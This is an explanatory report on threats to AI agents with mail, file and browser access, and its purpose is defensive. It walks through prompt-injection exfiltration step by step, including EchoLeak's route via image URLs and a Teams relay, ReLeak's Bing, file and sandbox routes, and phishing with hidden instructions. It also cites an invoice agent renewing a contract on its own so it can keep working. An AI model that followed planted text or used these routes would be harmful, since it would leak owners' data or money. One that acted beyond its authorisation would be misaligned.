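# AI agents with file, browser and messaging access: the threats that personal and enterprise deployments share

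## What these agents are and how they act

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, the result returns to the model, and the model chooses again. An action may be reading a file, opening a web page, sending an email or paying for something. A chatbot only returns text, and any action is up to the person reading it. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This working description fits most products. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for, who may also set its permissions.

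People now use agents to answer personal mail, companies use them to handle purchasing, and security teams use them to sort alerts. These deployments face the same kinds of threat because in each, the agent reads text that outsiders wrote while it holds its owner's access.

Agents acquired that access in stages. The first chat models only produced text. Developers then gave them tools such as web search and a place to run code, and later, cautiously at first, access to accounts. OpenAI trained Operator, its browser agent of early 2025, to ask for the user's input at critical points such as typing a password, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. In July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser with a command line and connectors for services such as Gmail and GitHub, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful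 ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. Isa Fulford, who helped build it, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user still started every task and that later agents should act without a request. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can act without one.

### One small task, step by step

The model takes in text, and often images, and produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools and memory and carries out the actions the model chooses. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, opening a page or sending an email. The harness gives the model a written description of each tool, and the model calls a tool by producing a short structured request with its name and the necessary details. The context is all the text the model receives at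 one step, whatever its source. A credential is a password, key or token that lets the agent act on a service.

Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop has told an agent to handle routine email from suppliers. A timber merchant writes that a delivery has been rescheduled, links to a page with the new dates, and asks whether they work. The agent reads the email, opens the page, checks the workshop's production calendar and replies.

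| Step | What the model requests | What enters the context | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Standing instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the tools, any saved notes | The key that gives the harness access to the model |
| 1 | Read the new email | Sender, subject, body and link | A mailbox token with permission to read |
| 2 | Open the link | The text of the page, or a picture of it | None for a public page; a saved login for a customer portal |
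| 3 | Open the production calendar | The contents of the file | The file permissions of the account the agent runs under, or a cloud-storage token |
| 4 | Send a reply | The reply itself and the mail service's confirmation | A mailbox token with permission to send |

After the fourth step, the model writes a short note to the owner instead of another tool request, so the harness ends the loop. Nobody set the order of the steps in advance. If the page had failed to load, the model might have searched for the merchant's site or written back to ask for the dates. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes OpenAI describing the same freedom in its 2025 agent. That model could open a page, download a file, run a command on the file and then view the output in the browser, choosing each step as it went.

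The context grows at every step of a short task like this one. By the time the model writes the reply, the owner's instruction, the merchant's email, a web page and a private calendar are all in one continuous text. The context can also include text from outside the task. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported that ChatGPT's default model would draw on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user had connected it, Gmail.

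A harness can keep credentials out of the model's context by attaching the token after the model has made its request. The model can then use a mailbox without the token entering its context, so the token can't leak through the model's output. A bad request still goes out with the owner's authority, however. The protection also depends on where the credentials are stored. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break working agents, point out that an agent on a personal machine would by default have access to every local file, credential and service. They ran their agents on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software), where the owner could grant access to one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar.

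What a credential permits matters as much as whether it stays secret. Quartz (2026) reported at its launch that ChatGPT's bank connection lets the chatbot read balances and transactions but not move money. A website password usually lets whoever logs in do anything the account holder can. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Dots can now sign in to sites through a password manager. An assessor therefore has to ask what each of those accounts permits as well as how many there are.

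### Memory, wake-ups and helpers

Persistent memory consists of notes that an agent saves and reads again in later sessions, which would otherwise start with nothing from earlier ones. In OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Shapira and colleagues tested, this memory is a set of ordinary text files. Some hold the agent's persona, its operating instructions and a profile of the user, and the harness puts these into the context on every turn. Others hold long-term notes and a daily log, which the agent can search. Before compressing a long context, the harness prompts the agent to write down whatever is important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, so a conversation can change how it behaves in later sessions.

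A scheduled wake-up is a time or event at which the harness starts the loop without a message from the owner. In OpenClaw's "heartbeat", which runs every 30 minutes by default, the harness tells the model to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. OpenClaw can also run jobs at set hours, such as a morning briefing at seven. Events can also start the loop. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that since 29 September an automation in ChatGPT can start when something changes in a connected app. If the workshop's agent were set up this way, the merchant's email would start the loop, and the sender would control when that happened.

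Agents have varied in how much they do with this freedom. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, which was under way in February 2026, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of what the agents did. Even agents told to work autonomously tended to ask for detailed directions. The researchers thought software faults might explain part of this, but they saw no change after an upgrade fixed some of the faults. These results are not a reliable guide now, because the consumer products of autumn 2026 are sold mainly on their ability to work unprompted.

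A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. It usually has its own context and returns a report. Some systems create sub-agents without a person's involvement, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. Consumers can use sub-agents too. Since October 2026, the Pro version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to split a task among several agents that work in parallel.

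Two terms from computer security describe what most often goes wrong. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do, by exploiting a purchasing agent's broad access.

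### The products in use in December 2026

Self-hosted personal assistants leave the most to their owners. OpenClaw runs on a machine the owner supplies and connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging channels, memory, tools and a schedule. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents Discord accounts, individual email addresses and unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights. Installation was laborious, and people often had to step in. The same paper reports that 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents, in its first weeks. Registrations are a rough sign of scale, but a poor measure of how many people run an agent or how many of those agents are OpenClaw's.

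Consumer agents run on the vendor's computers. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each of OpenAI's Dots works from its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, can operate its owner's laptop. When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, with read-only access to the owner's connected apps. Actions that could affect an account or share information must first pass an automatic review. Owners reach a Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and some can also text it on a line that only the owner can use. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the agents will soon have email addresses too. Unless OpenAI restricts who can email them, strangers will be able to send messages directly to the agents.

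OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The change to the Enterprise plan may matter more. At launch, Dots were in beta on that plan and administrators had to switch them on. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that they are now on by default. A company on the Enterprise plan may therefore have agents available to its staff without having decided to adopt them, so an assessment should begin by checking that setting.

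Meta released its rival, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It also runs on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser, and people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). Muse has the clearest adoption figure of any of these products. On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The figure does not show how many of them use Muse regularly or have connected their mail or anything else of value.

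A browser agent may act in sessions where the owner is already logged in, so it can use those accounts without a new password. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode that withholds the user's credentials. A desktop agent can reach local files and programs. Coding agents, which edit and run software on a developer's machine, are a common form of desktop agent. Consumer assistants overlap with this category, since a Dot can also work on a laptop. Desktop and browser agents are also spreading beyond the costlier subscriptions. In mid-2026, OpenAI made its agent for multi-step work available on every plan in the ChatGPT desktop app, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

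Enterprise workflow agents do jobs that span a team's systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, each of OpenAI's workspace agents has a workspace with files, code, tools and memory, asks for approvals as it works and keeps running when the user is offline. OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents. A personal assistant uses its owner's accounts, but the employer gives a specialist agent its own identity and credentials for a single job. OpenAI tested procurement and invoice processing internally, Riley reported, and customers start with small pilots. The separate identity lets a company cut off the agent without locking out an employee. It also lets the company give the agent less access than any employee has, though the agent's actual access depends on how the company configures it.

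Security operations agents take over part of the work of the team that monitors a company's computers for intrusions. An agent reads an alert, gathers related records from logs and other systems, and judges whether a person should look at it. Some agents can also respond, for example by disconnecting a computer or suspending an account. OpenAI's Codex Security Cloud does similar work on source code. It scans a company's repositories on demand or on a schedule, checks new changes, investigates what it finds and prepares fixes for people to review. An agent that handles alerts needs broad access to be useful, and an intruder may have written some of what it reads.

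## Mapping what an agent can read, hold and send

An assessment of any of these agents can begin with four lists. The first covers untrusted inputs, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its owner could have written. The second covers private stores, the places it can read that hold data or secrets the owner would not publish. The third covers outlets, the channels through which it can send data outside, including simple web requests. The fourth covers actions that change something, such as deleting a file, paying an invoice or editing a record.

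The lists should cover everything the agent's credentials permit, since an agent that only sorts mail may hold a token that can also send it. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate heads of security, adds the questions of which effects would be irreversible and which would be hard to detect afterwards. It also defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision has to be made. If an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies for approval, the approval step limits what it can send by that route. But the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they could leave by a route nobody listed.

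The table gives the lists for three illustrative agents.

| | Personal assistant | Purchasing agent | Security operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Incoming email, web pages, chat messages, shared documents, calendar invitations | Supplier emails, quotes, invoices, supplier websites | Log entries, alert text, suspicious emails and files, outside threat reports |
| Private stores | Mailbox, personal files, saved notes | Contracts, negotiated prices, suppliers' bank details | Staff activity records, system configurations, lists of unfixed weaknesses |
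| Outlets | Email, chat messages, web requests, file-sharing links | Email to suppliers, orders, web requests | Lookups at outside services, messages to contractors, web requests |
| Actions that change something | Delete mail, alter the calendar, pay for something, edit saved notes | Approve a payment, place an order, amend a contract, change a supplier's record | Disconnect a computer, suspend an account, close an alert, change a firewall rule |

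The products look quite different, but no cell is empty. A stranger's email, a supplier's invoice and an entry in a server log can all contain text from outside. The log entry is the easiest to overlook because logs look like internal records. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) warns that for agents running cloud systems, anything an attacker can write into a log line or an alert may act as an instruction. Some items belong on two lists. For example, an order to a supplier sends data out and commits money.

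### Why data theft needs three capabilities

The threats to an agent depend more on the capabilities it combines than on the job it does. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Models follow instructions in whatever they read, and they can't reliably rank those instructions by source because the context runs them all together. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three capabilities can therefore tell it to send private data to an address the attacker chooses.

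Removing any one of the three parts stops the theft, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's inbox. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never enters its context. If it has no access to private data, the instruction arrives but there is nothing to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the data does not reach the attacker.

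But the removal has to be complete, and outlets are easy to miss. Willison has collected cases on his blog. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could load images from outside sites, so data could leak when the user opened one. Anthropic restricted the page-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot to addresses supplied by the user or a search, or found on pages it had already fetched. But Ayush Paul built a site with links for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude followed them to spell out private details, including the user's name and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

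A single connector can also supply all three parts. Willison's example is the official connector for GitHub, where developers store and share code. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

Willison argues that removing one part is the only reliable protection, and that the outlets are usually the easiest to remove. The best evidence against him is a test that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to inject instructions into Anthropic's coding agent in auto mode, where software decides whether an action may proceed without asking the user. None succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious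 software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can keep writing new ones. The result is a reason to expect fewer successful attacks on that product, but it still has all three parts.

### Harm that needs no outlet

The trifecta describes data theft. An agent can also delete files, make fraudulent payments or enter false records, none of which requires private data to leave. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. No data leaves, but the company loses records it would need to investigate an intrusion.

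A fraudulent payment goes to an outside party, but through a channel that a purchasing agent uses every day, and it contains no secret for a filter to catch.

Meta widened the third part of the trifecta to cover such cases. Under its rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the rule treats untrusted input plus the ability to change state as safe, although that combination can do harm without private data. An agent that reads public web pages and updates a shop's public price list would pass, yet a hostile page could lead it to set every price to zero. Meta could reply that the price list is a sensitive system, but then the term would cover almost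 anything an agent can change. Listing actions separately avoids this problem.

### Counting the paths

The personal assistant in the table has five untrusted inputs, three private stores and four outlets. A theft needs one of each, so there are 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 possible paths. For example, text in a calendar invitation could lead the agent to read its saved notes and put them in a web request. Multiplying is reasonable because a single context has access to all the inputs, stores and outlets. If the harness gave web browsing its own context with no access to the private stores, some of these paths would no longer be possible.

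The number of paths grows faster than the lists do. A sixth input would add 12 paths, and a fifth outlet would add 15. A second messaging account would usually lengthen all three lists, because strangers can write to it, it holds private conversations and the agent can send from it. Adding one entry to each list would raise the total from 60 to 6 × 4 × 5 = 120. Neelou and colleagues claim that risk itself multiplies with users, connections and triggers, but they give no measurements to support this.

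The count is useful as a checklist. For each path, an assessor can ask what would stop the theft, and can see at once that closing one outlet removes 15 paths. It does not measure risk, for several reasons:

- The paths are not equally likely or equally harmful. Anyone can send an email, while sharing a document may require an existing contact, and a mailbox full of password resets is worth more to a thief than a folder of recipes.
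- An attacker needs only one path. Closing 30 of the 60 does not halve the chance of a theft if the easiest path is among those left.
- The total depends on how finely the assessor divides the lists. Someone who counted image loading and page visits as separate outlets would get 75 paths from the same agent.

The count also leaves out harms that don't involve sending data out. The same assistant has five inputs and four actions that change something, which makes another 20 input-action pairs to check.

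### Five classes of threat

The lists lead to five classes of threat, which differ in how the harm starts.

Any entry in the input row can contain outside text that the agent treats as instructions. An attacker can exploit this without access to the agent by putting text where the agent will read it.

Misused authority concerns the credentials behind the other three rows. It includes the confused deputy and any agent that has more access than its task requires. It can happen without hidden text, as when the insider asked directly for the firewall logs to be deleted.

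Add-ons are third-party code or instructions that extend an agent, including plugins and connectors. Poisoned add-ons and memory are a separate class of threat because they persist. A malicious email has to work when the agent reads it, but a malicious note in persistent memory can be loaded again in every later session, and the model may treat it as the agent's own record.

When one agent can send messages or files that another agent reads, a false statement or a planted instruction can spread to agents that the attacker could never have contacted directly.

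The last class, harm with no attacker, needs only the action row. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract.

Two official lists divide the subject differently. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance with five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has ten categories for agents, announced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The table shows the closest matches between the two lists.

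| Threat class | Five Eyes guidance | OWASP top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text taken as instruction | Behaviour | Agent goal hijack; unexpected code execution |
| Misused authority | Privilege; design and configuration | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Poisoned add-ons and memory | Structural; design and configuration | Supply chain vulnerabilities; memory and context poisoning |
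| Spread between agents | Structural | Insecure inter-agent communication; cascading failures |
| Harm with no attacker | Behaviour | Rogue agents; some tool misuse |
| Not a separate class | Accountability | Human-agent trust exploitation |

The OWASP categories match the five classes only loosely. Tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, so it falls under at least three of the classes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the GitHub case under supply chain vulnerabilities, but in Willison's account the attacker only had to file a public issue and did not tamper with the connector, which makes it a case of outside text taken as instruction. An assessor using the OWASP list should expect some incidents to fit two categories.

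In the Five Eyes guidance, accountability concerns whether anyone can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome. Poor records make every kind of harm harder to detect and repair, but they don't cause it. In human-agent trust exploitation, a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful, so human approval fails as a safeguard. An assessment of any threat needs to cover both problems.

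The evidence behind the categories was uneven when OWASP published its list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues named an example incident for six of the ten, but none for the two about communication and failures across several agents.

### Do the products differ too much?

The Frontier Model Forum objects to grouping conversational assistants, browsing agents and coding agents together, arguing that they differ substantially in architecture and in the security controls that suit them. Neelou and colleagues go further, writing that a coding agent and a voice agent have little in common beyond the need for security decisions. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed separate sets of controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, dividing them by architecture instead of by product.

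The objection is right about controls, but it does not show that the threats differ. In the same brief, the Forum lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools as attack vectors for agents in general, and recommends using the trifecta to think about their risks.

The survey by Neelou and colleagues supports that distinction. They scored 100 agents in ten classes in June 2026 and found all three parts of the trifecta in 98. Eight classes had no exceptions. Adversa AI, the security vendor that leads the project, has a commercial interest in how risky agents appear, although people from other companies and standards groups contributed.

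The method in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* relies on documents. An automated series of AI steps collects public evidence about each agent, builds a profile, assigns scores and checks them against the evidence. People review whatever it flags and approve the final set. The scores cover ten factors for the agent's exposure, six for the damage it could do and five for its defences, all on its default settings. Three yes-or-no questions, answered without regard to defences, test for the trifecta: whether the agent takes in content from outsiders, can read private data, and has any default channel to the outside.

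The 98% figure therefore measures exposure. It does not support the survey's claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production, because the scoring did not include live attacks on all 100 products. The selection rules also made a high figure likely, since each agent had to show at least two of four traits: autonomous action, tool use, persistent memory and the ability to break a task into steps. One passage of the survey defines the third part of the trifecta as the ability to execute tools, whereas Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* defines it as external communication, which matches the published method. The figure is still decent evidence that popular agents in very different lines of work combine the same three capabilities.

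Only 11% of the agents had both broad capabilities and strong defences. That number may be too low for closed products, since the method limits the score of any defence that outsiders can't verify.

Products differ in what is at stake, who is in charge and what defences they have. According to Neelou and colleagues, an injected instruction that leaks data from a cloud-hosted assistant can take over the whole machine when the assistant is self-hosted. A developer can usually reverse a bad code change, but a payment may be final within moments. If an agent uses its user's login, an attacker's actions appear in the logs as the user's, whereas an agent with its own account leaves a separate trail.

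The owner of a self-hosted assistant is often its only administrator. According to OpenAI's guide, when a company uses a platform run by a provider, the provider takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service, but the company still decides who may use the agent, what data it may reach and when it needs approval. Agents that employees install themselves may bypass all of those decisions, along with the company's login and data-loss controls.

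Defences vary most of all. In the survey, agents that control a whole desktop scored zero for checks on their output and had the weakest isolation of any class. Business process agents did much better, mainly because they inherit approval steps and role-based permissions from the platforms they run on, but output checks were their weakest defence too. This class includes back-office and security investigation agents, so it would probably cover the purchasing agent and the security operations agent in the table.

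## Tracing how outside text becomes an action

When the workshop's agent replies to the timber merchant, the harness passes the whole context to the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model generates a request to send an email in the same way as it generates the email's wording. Any part of the context, including a web page, a calendar invitation or a log entry, can shift the probabilities and so change what the agent does.

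Developers use special tokens to mark where the owner's message starts and where a tool's result starts, and they train the model to follow instructions in the first but not in the second. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learnt to give them weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would follow a certain planted instruction 30 times in 100, and that further training cuts this to 1 in 200. That is a large improvement, but nothing in the model blocks the instruction outright. The lower rate also holds only for that wording, and an attacker can look for another that the training didn't cover.

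Handling mail makes the separation harder because the agent has to act on some outside requests to be useful. When the merchant's email asks whether the new delivery dates suit the workshop, the owner wants the agent to act on it. The agent has to judge which requests fall within its task, and a fraudulent request to send an invoice to a different address can look like normal business.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

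Security engineers have dealt with a similar fault in databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. An older website might paste a visitor's text directly into a command, such as one that looks up a customer by name. If the visitor typed SQL instead of a name, the database could run it, and the visitor might be able to read or alter everything stored there. This attack is called SQL injection.

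The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database never interprets the value as part of the command, whatever it contains.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that a language model has no such slot. Engineers can enforce the difference between commands and values in a database because it processes them differently, but in a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting suspicious text, training models to rank instructions and marking the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

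David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that an attacker will sometimes be able to use the model's authority, and limit what that authority allows. David C also worries that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software in much the same way.

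The argument shows that current models offer no guarantee, but they could still fail rarely enough to be acceptable for some jobs. The NCSC post advises against language models only for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. So an assessor needs to know how attacks work in real products and how often they succeed.

### EchoLeak, from an email to a web request

In June 2025 the research team Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Only employees can ask it questions. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later analysis of the case, describes an attacker who has no account or inside help and can only email someone who occasionally uses Copilot.

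Microsoft had defences at several points. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming content, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser could load images only from approved sites. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack got past all of them:

1. The attacker's email reached the mailbox. The classifier missed it because it never mentioned an AI and read like instructions to the employee.
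2. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email as relevant. To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email that covered many common office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions under each.
3. The email was now in the same context as the company's internal documents. Following its instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information it could find and put it into a web address.
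4. Copilot's answer included an image at that address. A browser loads images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click. The filter should have removed the image, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing the link.
5. The browser would not contact the attacker's server directly, because the server was not an approved site. But a Microsoft Teams service was approved, and it would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the server recorded the address with the secret in it.

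The email also included an instruction not to cite it, so the employee would not have seen it among the answer's sources.

The outlet was the window in which the employee read the answer, and Copilot never used a tool to send anything. This matters for the lists in the previous section, because an assessor who looked only at the agent's tools would have concluded that Copilot had no way to send data to an outsider.

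Ravia blames the classifier's failure partly on a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would help, but classification would still be difficult because the same sentence can instruct a person or a model. Ravia says no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and confirmed that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak was only a demonstration. The Next Web reported that it still had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

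### What the same team found in 2026

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot that require no click. Aim Labs had by then become part of the network security company Cato Networks. The new attacks make it less convincing to attribute EchoLeak to a few careless filters and an old model, GPT-4, which Copilot ran on at the time. Each attack starts as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data leaves.

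| Outlet | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images in answers | Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it to an outside server while fetching the image | 15 November |
| Files Copilot creates | Copilot saved an Office or PDF document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing of stored files followed the link | 11 November |
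| Code Copilot runs | The code got around the network isolation of its sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) and sent the data directly | 17 September |

The file attack would be hard to spot because Microsoft's servers sent the data between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). A monitor that watched only the conversation would have missed it. The code attack shows the risk of relying on documentation. Microsoft's documentation stated that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, so an assessor who trusted it would have wrongly ruled out the sandbox as a way for data to leave.

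SearchLeak, an earlier attack on Copilot that needed one click, had already used Bing as a relay. Flaws in which a trusted server fetches an address on someone else's behalf are old and well understood, but they became more serious once an outsider's email could direct an assistant that reads private files.

In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes Cato, which found the attacks, as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to be pessimistic, but the facts support a narrower criticism. More than a year after EchoLeak, text from an outside email could still direct Copilot, and Microsoft's classifiers stopped none of the three attacks. Faisal points out that when Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each addition created another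 way for data to leak. The fixes closed those routes, but they don't show that Copilot can now tell an email's contents from its user's instructions.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the Bing route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learnt of it. Customers had no update to install that would have closed it sooner. Cato knew of no real attacks that used any of the three flaws.

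### Attempts in real mailboxes

Criminals have started adding prompt injections to ordinary email fraud. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants, which the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The sample email came from a public-sector domain but appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox. It gave the recipient a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. Security scanners often can't open such files. The email also contained hidden text that could lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary.

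An assistant with no power to act could still help this attack, because the harmful step is a person opening the attachment. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email makes the assistant add a false priority task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusts the summary might then make the change themselves.

In the second campaign, the attackers tried to make the agent itself act. Sublime Security, another email security company, observed the campaign on 22 October and published its findings four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for about $88,000 purportedly from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the target's own chief executive or co-founder, invented an earlier exchange of messages and offered a 10%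 discount that would soon expire. Invisible characters in the email spelt out an instruction to forward the message and its invoice, unchanged, to an address that appeared to belong to the target's accounts payable department.

The forwarding address appears to have been at the target's own domain. If so, a rule that let the agent write only to colleagues would not have stopped the attack. Such a rule protects secrets, but this attacker wanted to get a false invoice into the payment process, where it would seem to come from the financial controller. An internal message from a purchasing agent can therefore be as dangerous as an external one.

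Neither campaign has a confirmed loss. Barracuda did not say how many of the emails it described were in circulation, and Trent reports no payment made because an agent forwarded an invoice. This is limited reassurance, because email security companies see messages as they arrive but little of what happens afterwards, so their reports will tend to record attempts. A victim might also never learn that an assistant was involved, since the forwarded invoice would look like any other email from the controller's account.

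Counts of emails with hidden text can greatly overstate the number of attacks on agents. Microsoft (2026) searched for invisible characters in email to find prompt injection. An early version of the search matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft corrected this, matches rose sharply on 9 February, but they were finance-themed phishing emails that used the characters to get past spam filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks since April that used hidden text to confuse filters. Some of those filters use AI, but the aim was to get the email delivered, not to make an agent do something.

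### How often attacks succeed

A working attack proves that a product can fail. To measure how often it fails, testers use the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The security company Gray Swan measured this rate in a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants had to plant text in material the agent would read and manipulate the agent without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

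Overall, 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The average participant made 586 attempts, about 19 of which succeeded. Participants were competing to break the models, so they put in far more effort than a typical fraudster would put into one email, though a determined attacker could match it.

No model resisted every attack, but failure rates may still have differed widely between models. If participants had divided their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000. A model that failed once in 1,000 attempts would then have failed about 21 times, and would be listed as hijacked alongside one that failed 2,000 times. The 3.2% average does not show how much the models differed.

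The average also depends on how people compete, because failed early guesses lower it and polished copies of a working attack raise it. It is therefore not the chance that a particular email will succeed against a particular agent.

Attack success rates also depend on who the attacker is. Gray Swan's earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), included cases in which the user was the attacker. In one, a user persuaded a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Success rates from such tests apply to attackers who can converse with the agent and press it over several turns. They are a poor guide to the risk for a personal assistant that only its owner can address, because an outside attacker has to put the whole attack into an email or web page and wait for the agent to read it.

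### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

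| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (the competition's average) | 28% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

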